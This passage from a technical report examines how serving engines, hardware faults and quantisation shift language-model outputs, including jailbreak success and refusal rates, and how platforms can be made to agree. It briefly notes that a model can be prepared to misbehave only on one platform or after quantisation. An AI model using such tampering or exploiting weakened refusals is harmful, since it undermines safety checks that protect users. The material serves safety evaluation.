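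Apart from differences in default settings, the remaining variation is mostly numerical drift. On the H100, the DeepSeek model's scores on the reference, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM were within 0.3 points of each other. Pape and colleagues traced the model's internal numbers layer by layer and found that no single layer caused the drift. Small differences built up across layers until a different token scored highest.

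They also switched individual optimisations off to see what each one did:

- *Prefix caching* stores the work already done on the beginning of a prompt, such as an assistant's standing instructions, and reuses it for later requests. This changes how the engine divides up the prompt, and therefore the order of additions. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points on llama.cpp.
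- *CUDA graphs* are sequences of GPU operations that the engine records once and replays as a unit. Switching them off moved GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points and often left the total unchanged, although some individual answers still differed.
- *Tie-breaking* matters when two tokens have exactly the same 16-bit score. PyTorch always takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searched for the top token in parallel and took whichever one its threads happened to deliver. Making it follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, and changed other results little or not at all.

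A change of 3.5 points on GPQA amounts to seven questions. None of these optimisations consistently helped or harmed the models, as one would expect from rounding. A default setting such as the repetition penalty is easier to notice, because it can push many answers in the same direction.

The jailbreak result calls for more caution. The test used JailbreakBench, whose standard set has 100 harmful requests. On a set of that size, the DeepSeek model's 8.9-point spread is about nine requests, and repeating the runs with new random seeds adds no new requests. The spread also compares the best and worst of six programs, which makes chance differences look larger. How convincing it is depends on how many individual outcomes changed. If nine changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a result about 0.2% of the time. If 31 changed, 20 in one direction and 11 in the other,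 the net gap would be the same, but chance would produce it about 7% of the time.

Llama 3.1 8B stayed robust on every engine in this test. On vLLM, jailbreaks succeeded against it 2% of the time, compared with 52% for the DeepSeek model. If half of all jailbreaks succeed against a model, it probably has many requests where a small change in the scores decides the outcome, and Llama probably has few. Pape and colleagues traced causes only in the mathematics and science tests, so it isn't clear whether the start marker, the penalty or rounding changed the jailbreak rate. The figure of 8.9 points also doesn't apply to other models.

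### Faults that reached customers

Rounding and defaults can change a model's answers even when a platform works as its developers intended, but faults can change them too. Anthropic has what it calls "strict equivalence standards" for the GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips that run its Claude models. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

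From 5 August, the routing error, which was unrelated to arithmetic, sent some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the service spread its load sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the service tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

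The share of misrouted requests also depended on the platform customers used. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A customer testing through Google's service would almost certainly have missed the fault.

On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

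The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The cause was a mismatch in precision:

1. The model computed the probabilities of possible next tokens in BF16.
2. The TPU's vector processor, which handles operations of this kind, works natively in FP32. By default, the compiler may convert some BF16 operations to FP32 to make the program faster.
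3. The compiler converted some of the operations that select a token and left others in BF16.
4. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were therefore comparing slightly different numbers, and could identify different tokens.
5. When that happened, the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the selection.

Two correct operations can rank the scores 5.01 and 5.00 differently because BF16 stores them as the same number. An operation in FP32 ranks the token with 5.01 higher, while an operation in BF16 treats the two tokens as tied and may choose the other one. Code that relies on both operations choosing the same token can then drop the one with the highest score. The extra precision caused the error because it applied to only part of the calculation. Anthropic later concluded that the compiler's default setting allowed this behavior.

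Anthropic had first worked around the precision mismatch. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that selects tokens, which fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, this one an error in the compiler. The TPU servers used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. This search should make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

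This fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company reversed the change and replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which by then slowed performance much less than before. It also moved some more operations to FP32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

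Anthropic's usual checks before releasing a change did not catch these faults. The checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, a few manual tests and a trial on a small group of servers. The company gave several reasons for the failure. Claude often recovers from a single wrong token, so a benchmark may still mark the final answer correct. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

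An average score could have revealed little about such faults. If a model passes 90% of a 1,000-prompt evaluation, its score has a standard error of about 0.95 points. A fault that ruins the responses to 0.8% of requests would lower the expected score by only 0.7 points. An evaluation that connects directly to a test server would also miss a routing error, however common the error was among customers. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

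The postmortem covers the quality of answers and does not report any change in Claude's refusals or other safety behaviour. It matters for safety because safety evaluations were among the checks that failed to reveal the faults. A compiler that can drop the most probable token could, in principle, drop the first word of a refusal, and a good average score on the TPU platform would not rule this out.

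These faults were all accidental, but researchers cited by Pape and colleagues have shown that an attacker can make a model misbehave on a chosen platform but not on others.

### One open model at many hosting companies

A developer that publishes its model's weights has little control over how other companies run them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and users reported that the models used tools less reliably at some hosts than at others. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks for this by sending 4,000 requests to each host and comparing the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

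The comparison produces two scores. The agreement score measures whether the model, when run by the host, calls a tool on the same requests as on Moonshot's service. It combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host reproduced. The validity score is the share of the host's tool calls that are correctly formatted.

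Moonshot tested 11 outside hosts of its model Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025. The share of tool calls that were valid ranged from 83% to 100%. Two hosts fell below 73%, the minimum Moonshot accepts for agreement with its own service on when to call a tool. Among 12 hosts of an earlier model, K2 0905, validity ranged from 72% to 100%, and two hosts also missed the agreement threshold, which was 80% for that model. One of them, Groq, produced only valid calls but scored 69.5% for agreement, so its copy called tools on noticeably different requests. The other, Nebius, made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 by Moonshot's service.

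Moonshot's own service varies enough to make these seemingly low thresholds reasonable. When Moonshot tested its K2 Thinking service repeatedly, average agreement was only 76%, because the model sampled tokens randomly at a temperature of 1.0. A host's score of 74% is therefore close to the best that can be expected, and it would be a mistake to judge it against 100%.

The scores don't identify a cause, because a host may differ from Moonshot in its chips, engine, number format and prompt handling all at once. For K2 0905, Moonshot also tested the open-source engines directly, and validity was 76% on vLLM and 73% on SGLang. Four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73%. These similar scores suggest that the hosts shared a software shortcoming, whatever chips they used.

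vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to find such shortcomings. In the first test of K2 0905 on vLLM, only 218 tool calls succeeded, out of more than 1,200 that should have. The arithmetic was not to blame. Three errors in the handling of text explained most of the failures:

- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model carried on with the conversation as plain text. The model's files accepted the relevant option only through a catch-all argument, and vLLM, as a security measure, passed on only options that the files declared by name.
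- vLLM converted empty messages into a list structure. The model's template expected simple text, and copied the programming notation for the list into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the official format. Moonshot's own service avoided many such calls by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages before the model received them.

After the first two repairs, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, often because the model called a tool that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

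The Enforcer is part of Moonshot's service and does not come with the weights. A company that tested Kimi K2 on Moonshot's service and then moved it to its own servers would lose this restriction without changing the model. In the tenancy example, the assistant might then try to send an email during a request for which the application had offered only the file search, and the application itself would have to reject the call.

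Moonshot AI has since widened its tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later model Kimi K2.6, attributes many of the odd benchmark results users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by locking the temperature and top-p for the model's reasoning mode on its own service. Differences between that service and outside hosts remained, and Moonshot called them "widespread" after testing various providers.

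The new verifier has six parts. The first checks that a host enforces the right settings, and the host must pass it before the others begin. Two parts test image processing, one tests tool calls and one tests programming. Another uses competition mathematics problems, whose long answers can expose memory faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each.

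Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it is testing its competitors, and it treats its own service as correct by definition. It has published the test code and half of the tool-call requests, so others can check part of its work. None of the six parts tests refusals, so a host could pass them all even if its copy of the model refused fewer harmful requests than Moonshot's.

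## Lower numerical precision and the model's refusals

Quantisation can make a copy of a model refuse less than the original. Going from BF16 to INT4 shrinks the assistant's 27-billion-weight model enough to fit on a workstation card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It also speeds up answers, because the chip has less to read for each token. If a phone's memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the four-billion-weight model can produce at most about six tokens a second in BF16 and 25 in INT4. The phone app therefore practically needs quantisation, while the operator of a GPU cluster can decide whether the savings are worth the risk. Either way, the operator needs to know whether a model that passed its safety tests in BF16 still refuses the same requests after quantisation.

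### How quantisation works

Take a weight of 0.337. To quantise it, software divides it by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. With a step of 0.01, the weight becomes 34 steps, or 0.34. With a step of 0.1, it becomes 3 steps, or 0.3, and the error grows from 0.003 to 0.037. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the operation as

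Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

Here s is the step and z is an offset, which is zero in the example.

The step between available values depends on the number of bits and the range of the weights. If a group of weights runs from −0.7 to 0.8, the step is 0.1 in INT4 and about 0.006 in INT8. One unusually large weight increases the step for its whole group, so many methods use small groups. If every 64 weights share a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, these add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

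Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, first run sample text through the model and then choose the stored values to change the model's output as little as possible. In quantisation-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding while training the model, so that the weights can adapt to it. This takes more data and computing time, and further training can weaken refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that quantisation-aware training tends to make models less safe, while the results for post-training methods are mixed.

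In weight-only quantisation, the chip stores the model's weights as small whole numbers but converts them back to a 16-bit format before multiplying. Full INT8 computation also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and multiplies whole numbers directly. This can be faster on accelerators with suitable circuits, but activations change with every prompt, so it is harder to choose a rounding step that suits them all. SmoothQuant, a method that fixes the steps in advance, worked on two of the three models that Al Hakim and colleagues tested. On the third, Gemma 7B, it produced only invalid or irrelevant replies. Rounding activations to 4 bits is harder still. When Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits by the simplest method, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.2 to 118. An operator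 comparing two platforms therefore needs to know which numbers each one rounds and to how many bits.

### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

An operator will usually check first whether a quantised copy still gives good answers. Kadadekar found nine copies whose quality held steady but which refused far fewer requests, and an operator who checked only quality would have missed the drop. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies, and the study included only 11 copies of those types. It covered six models with up to about seven billion weights.

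The largest loss was in Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals of harmful requests fell by 68 points after GPTQ quantisation. Its BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, rose by 8.5 points. Rounding probably did not improve the model, but a team relying on this score would have approved the quantised version. Other quality measures were no more dependable. Kadadekar paired quality and safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

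Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did less damage. The study included copies of all six models in this format, which is used by llama.cpp. Based on the labels that a second language model, the judge, gave each reply, none of the models' refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points.

### Whether the pattern of rounding errors matters

Quantising a model adds a small error to each weight. If random errors of the same size affected refusals just as much, the choice of 4-bit method would hardly matter. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether they do, using three chat models with three to four billion weights each, about the size of the assistant's phone version. The main quantised copies used simple rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights.

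Two of the models changed, in opposite directions:

- Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. On 400 prompts, its compliance fell from 45.0% in BF16 to 34.8% at 4 bits. It switched from compliance to refusal on 54 prompts and from refusal to compliance on 13.
- Qwen2.5 3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests. The original went on to give harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2%. On the jailbreak prompts, where the model began its own reply, there was no clear change.

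The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no statistically significant change in either test.

The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 points, but treated plainly worded harmless requests about as before. The copy had therefore become stricter about a style of writing without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so Llama's result only looks like an improvement.

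Kaya then made copies with errors of the same size but in different patterns. Simple rounding turns the weight of 0.337 into 0.3, an error of −0.037. For a "mirror" copy, Kaya reversed the sign of every error, which would turn this weight into 0.374. For three other copies, Kaya shuffled the real errors within each group, and for another three, Kaya used random noise of matching size. The table shows the change in harmful compliance from the BF16 original, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

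| Copy | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random copies, on average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror copy | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The shuffled and random errors had almost no effect on average, and reversing the real errors reversed the direction of the change. Neither result from reversing the errors is statistically significant alone, but both differ clearly from the copy with the real errors. Halving or doubling the real errors scaled the change roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to determine whether refusals rise or fall. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, whose three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real change.

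With the errors halved, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but its ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed, so a perplexity check would probably miss the drop in compliance.

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies to see how much the verdicts vary when quantisation does little harm. In the test with supplied openings, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. No model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. If a 4-bit copy answers a few prompts that its original refuses, that is therefore not enough to show that quantisation has weakened its refusals.

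### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find that quantised models refuse less, some find little change and some find that they refuse more. How each model was quantised probably explains more of this disagreement than model size does. The choice of prompts and the way responses were graded also explain part of it.

4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently depending on the quantization method. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made Qwen2.5 3B 4.8 points more compliant, about as much as simple rounding did, but left Llama 3.2 3B almost unchanged. Q4_K_M had no clear effect on either model. It uses slightly more bits per weight than simple rounding in groups of 64, but the extra bits don't explain the Qwen result, because a simply rounded copy of Qwen with the same five bits per weight became 4.1 points more compliant.

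Knowing the quantisation method isn't enough to predict its effect on refusals either. Kadadekar found that GPTQ cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusals by 21 points, while Kaya found that it lowered the same model's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.2 points. The two studies used different quantisation software, prompts and judges, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

Using 8 bits usually did less damage than using 4. Al Hakim and colleagues compared five methods on three models with seven or eight billion weights. The most stable were dynamic methods, which choose the rounding steps for activations while the model runs. But both dynamic methods used 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ used 4. SmoothQuant, which also uses 8 bits but fixes its steps in advance, was nearly as stable on the two models where it worked, so the number of bits may explain much of the dynamic methods' advantage.

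*Model size.* Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, report that models with fewer than four billion weights lose more refusals than larger ones. They gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after 4-bit quantisation. The paper reports how many refusals each model lost and how many outcomes changed in total. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, subtracting one from the other gives the refusals gained:

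| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 |

The three smaller models lost an average of 6.3 refusals and the three larger ones 5.0, a very small difference with 100 prompts. Five of the six models gained at least as many refusals as they lost. The paper's highest figure for lost refusals, 14%, comes from pruning, a different technique that removes weights.

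Other results give more reason to worry about very small models. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B by 62 percentage points and that of the 3B version by 23. Small models can also lose the ability to write coherently. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B gave highly repetitive replies to 42% of a set of unsafe requests, compared with 3% for the original. Size may well matter, but four billion weights is not an established dividing line.

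Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B on several kinds of task, with 300 prompts for each. With 4-bit integers, the model complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. Its compliance with openly harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark rose less, from 14.7% to 19.0%, and with AWQ it fell to 11.0%. The researchers suggest that quantisation does more damage where the right response depends on nuance.

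The study ran each test once and gave no margins of error. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, chance could explain a difference of up to about eight points on the deception test and six on SORRY-Bench. The 11-point rise in deception is therefore probably real, but both changes on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance. The study didn't compare categories of harm, so it doesn't show whether a quantised model is more likely to help with fraud, for example, than with weapons.

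The effect of lower precision on refusals can depend as much on the language of the prompts as on their subject. Al Hakim and colleagues gave each model harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe replies by 0.1 percentage points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. For Llama 3.1 8B, the losses were 4.6, 8.4 and 16.5 points. An operator who tested the quantized Qwen model only in English would have missed the much larger losses in Korean and Arabic.

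Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of terms, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". This rule would count a reply that calls a plan dangerous and then explains it, but miss "I won't help with that". Such errors can be large. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's keyword rule and judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. By the judge's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points, compared with 68 on the study's main refusal measure. But when Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, it agreed with the first on 90% of them, and every copy classed as having lost refusals stayed in that group.

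Kaya checked the judge against human labels, all of them Kaya's own. Both showed that the copy of Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful replies more often, but the judge put the rise at 6.2 points and the human labels put it at 19.4, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most replies stopped at a limit of 128 tokens. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only once harmful content had appeared, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

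Automatic graders can also mistake incoherent replies for harmful ones. After Gemma 7B was quantized with SmoothQuant, its replies were useless to anyone, yet graders scored them as 100% harmful on two benchmarks. Incoherent replies may also have inflated the result for Qwen3 1.7B, whose measured compliance with unsafe requests rose by 21 points at 4 bits. An operator should count incoherent replies separately, because they are a sign of a broken model rather than of weaker refusals.

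In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) argue that a quantised model's replies alone can't show whether it has stopped recognising danger or still recognises it but no longer refuses. They propose instead reading the model's internal numbers just before its first word. This could help engineers find the cause of a failure, but similar measurements have not predicted behaviour well so far. Kadadekar examined the "refusal direction", a pattern in the internal numbers that is closely tied to refusing, and found it almost unchanged in every quantised copy examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved both affected models along this direction as expected, but it also moved some copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

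### Keeping refusals while quantising

Al Hakim and colleagues propose leaving the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits. For safety, they score each weight by how strongly it affects the model's responses to harmful requests, then subtract its effect on ordinary instructions. They score fairness in a similar way. They add the two scores, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantise the rest with AWQ.

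The method had its largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are the percentage of safe replies:

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

The protected copy is much safer than the original on this test, so the method did more than preserve the original's behaviour. The researchers report that the protected copy follows ordinary instructions about as well as before. An operator would still have to check whether it refuses many more harmless requests, as Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama did.

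The method also loses most of the memory savings. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight. The assistant's phone model would need about 5.6 gigabytes, compared with 2 in INT4 and 8 in BF16. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce this to about 3.2 gigabytes. At that setting, Llama still gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on two English benchmarks, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points. A mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit weights may also need its own kernels on each accelerator.

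Wee and colleagues change what the quantisation software tries to achieve. Many methods adjust the weights and activations before rounding, so that the output stays close to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, which is to keep the copy away from the "pre-trained" model, the version that existed before the developer taught it to follow instructions and refuse. The software minimises

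L = L(pull) − α · L(push)

The first term measures the distance between the copy and the finished chat model over the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second measures the distance between the copy and the pre-trained model over the 500 tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models differ most. Subtracting this second distance means that the software gets a better score by increasing it. The researchers set α, which controls the strength of this effect, to 0.75. They used 128 samples of ordinary text and no special safety data.

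They tested the method with both weights and activations at 4 bits. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6%. It scored 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one, which recovered about half of the loss. On Qwen2 7B the gain was only 0.3 points. This gain may not be real, because SafetyBench has about 11,400 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points.

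On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was only slightly higher, at 8.41 compared with 8.29 for the best existing method. Quantising a seven-billion-weight model took only about four minutes longer (26 instead of 22), and the quantised model runs no slower. But the software needs the pre-trained model, which an operator may not have if the developer has released only the chat version.

The main weakness is the test, because choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing a refusal. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B that Agnihotri and colleagues tested scored three points higher than its original on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, even though it wrote many repetitive replies. Wee and colleagues do report better resistance to jailbreaks on Qwen2 7B, but an operator would need to measure refusals in its own copy before relying on the method.

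### What to test again

The operator has to test the exact file that each platform loads, because rounding errors depend on the number of bits, the group size and the sample texts, and can also change with a new version of the quantisation software. For the phone, the right comparison is with the same four-billion-weight model in BF16, because using the 27-billion-weight model would mix the effect of quantisation with the effect of a smaller model.

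Each quantised version needs new results for:

- plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, in every language that the app supports;
- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones;
- tool calls, such as sending an email, because Li and colleagues cite evidence that quantisation can impair tool use even when a model's general abilities hold up;
- any guard model that the operator has also quantised, and any activation monitor, because quantisation changes the numbers that it reads.

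A paired equivalence test, like the one for the GPU and TPU platforms, is a good way to compare the lower-precision model with the original. Testing an 8-bit copy as well helps show how many verdicts change for no important reason. People should then read the replies whose verdicts differ, since automatic graders are least reliable on those.

Where memory allows, 8 bits is the safer choice, though the phone model would need about 4 gigabytes instead of 2. Kaya found no 8-bit copy with a statistically significant change in its overall rate after correcting for the number of tests. 8-bit copies still need testing, because Li and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Phi-3.5 mini complied with eight of 100 harmful prompts that the original had refused. Testing the quantised file also guards against deliberate tampering, since someone can prepare a model that looks safe until it is quantised.

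## Making platforms agree, and testing how far they do

An operator that wants its GPU and TPU platforms to treat customers alike can make them compute identical results, allow differences up to a stated limit, or replay a sample of each platform's answers on a machine it trusts. Identical results are the hardest to dispute, but producing them slows the model down and is difficult across different chips.

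### Identical results on one kind of GPU

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which keep the size of a batch from changing a request's numerical results. They add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. vLLM and SGLang now have modes built on this idea. At a temperature of zero, a platform running such a mode gives the same answer to a prompt regardless of how busy it is.

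The fixed order slows the kernel, because it can no longer split its sums to suit the batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, timed one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA's library peaked at 527 trillion operations a second and the Lab's kernel at 194. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need repeatable answers. With ten ordinary requests in a batch, the system produced 845 tokens a second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request had to be repeatable, the whole batch used the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415.

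LLM-42 avoids most of this loss by generating tokens in the usual way and checking them afterwards:

1. The engine produces a run of tokens, for instance 64, while other customers' requests come and go in the batch.
2. It passes those tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size. Most kernels use the same order of additions whenever the input has the same size, so this pass gives the same result every time.
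3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the checking pass's choice at that point and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results for those tokens with the ones from the checking pass, and carries on from there.

The customer sees only checked tokens. Checking adds little overhead because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. When one of eleven requests had to be repeatable, throughput was 911 tokens a second. When every request had to be repeatable, the engine recomputed at most 11% of tokens in any of eight workloads. An operator can therefore ask for repeatable answers only where it needs them, such as in a safety audit.

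### Identical results on different GPUs

Even then, an A100 and an H100 can give different results, because they can run different kernels and their tensor cores round differently. Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to make the rounding errors so small that they seldom matter. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. This takes 34% less memory than keeping everything in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's answers on MATH500 diverged between configurations, compared with more than 90% in BF16.

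LayerCast still can't guarantee a match, since NVIDIA's library may pick a different kernel on each GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, worked out how often the remaining differences change a token. They recorded the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and the share below any smaller threshold was proportionally lower. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063 in BF16, but only by 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. Half of these shifts widen the gap, which leaves the token unchanged. This implies that about three tokens in 1,000 change in BF16, and one or two in a million with LayerCast. A 300-token answer would change about 60% of the time in BF16 and less than once in 1,000 with LayerCast. Ten times the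 precision gives roughly a tenth of the token changes, so extra precision alone never removes them all.

Cooper and colleagues therefore built ReproFuse, which also stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but fixes the order of additions on every GPU. Its kernels follow four rules:

- *Standard arithmetic only.* The kernels avoid tensor cores, whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document. They use the GPU's ordinary multiply-add instruction, which follows the IEEE 754 standard and gives the same bits on every generation. When the researchers allowed tensor cores in nine test multiplications, the A100 and L40S still agreed on all nine, but the H100 differed from both every time. PyTorch's switch for turning this tensor-core mode off had no effect on these kernels, so an engineer has to set it for each operation.
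- *No tuning on the device.* Engines often time several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keep the fastest. Given the same choices, the three GPUs agreed on a version for only three of nine matrix sizes, and on one GPU a repeated search changed its own answer for one size. ReproFuse picks the version from the size of the matrices alone.
- *Fixed pieces in a fixed order.* The number of pieces in a sum depends only on the sum's length, and the kernel adds the subtotals in a set order. A common rule that splits sums to fill the chip would use two, eight and 16 pieces on the A100, L40S and H100 respectively.
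- *No influence from the batch.* A request's additions follow the same order in any batch of up to 64. At 65 the kernel changes its settings, and the results can change too.

The third rule is also relevant to the dispute over whether timing or batch size causes a single platform's answers to vary. When the researchers added partial results to the total in whatever order they finished, 50 runs gave 50 different results in most tests. But Gond and colleagues write that the kernels used to run language models do not add numbers this way, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's view that timing is rarely the cause.

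Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on NVIDIA GPUs from three generations (an A100, an L40S and an H100). ReproFuse gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPUs in every case. LayerCast never did, although its results matched on some pairs of GPUs when they happened to use the same kernel.

They then ran three models on four sets of questions. In BF16, the models produced different tokens on different GPUs for between 31% and 100% of problems. LayerCast cut this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse cut it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the tokens differed on one of 1,319 mathematics problems, but the final answer was the same. They traced that difference to the attention kernel on the H100.

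ReproFuse does not replace that kernel, because it covers only the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its weights. Existing software still handles attention, normalisation and the choice of token. So far, ReproFuse runs only on NVIDIA hardware. The same reasoning should hold for any chip that follows the arithmetic standard, but the paper calls agreement across vendors "an open problem". An operator would first have to show that a TPU can do this arithmetic at a usable speed.

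The reported speed-up of 1.17 to 3.1 times is relative to LayerCast. Ordinary serving is harder to beat because it uses tensor cores. In the paper's kernel tests, standard arithmetic typically took 2.4 times as long as 32-bit tensor-core arithmetic when generating tokens, and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts.

### Whether identical results are worth their price

The safety argument for identical results is that evidence from one platform would hold on the other. If the GPU platform refused a prompt, the other platform would too, so users could not get around the refusal by switching. Engineers could also treat any difference as a fault without having to agree on how much difference is acceptable, and an investigator could reproduce a disputed answer.

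But platforms that agree exactly can still be unsafe. If a certain phrasing gets the assistant to explain how to track a former partner, exact arithmetic will make that phrasing work on every platform. Platforms can also still disagree for other reasons, such as a missing filter, a guard model that times out, or a request that goes to the wrong server.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable depends a great deal on the software. According to Cooper and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab put the slowdown of its matrix multiplications at about 20%. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode lost 24% to 36% of its throughput on large offline workloads, so an operator would have to buy 1.3 to 1.6 times as many chips to handle the same traffic. Kadadekar estimated, after checking by hand, that batching changed the refusal decision on about 0.16% of prompts. Most operators would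 probably prevent more harm by spending the money for extra chips on better refusals and larger tests.

Repeatable answers still seem worth having for debugging and investigations, where LLM-42's selective approach keeps the overhead low. But an operator that runs a safety evaluation in a repeatable mode and serves customers in the ordinary one has tested a slightly different platform from the one it sells. It should therefore run at least part of the evaluation in the ordinary mode.

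### Tolerances and the faults they let through

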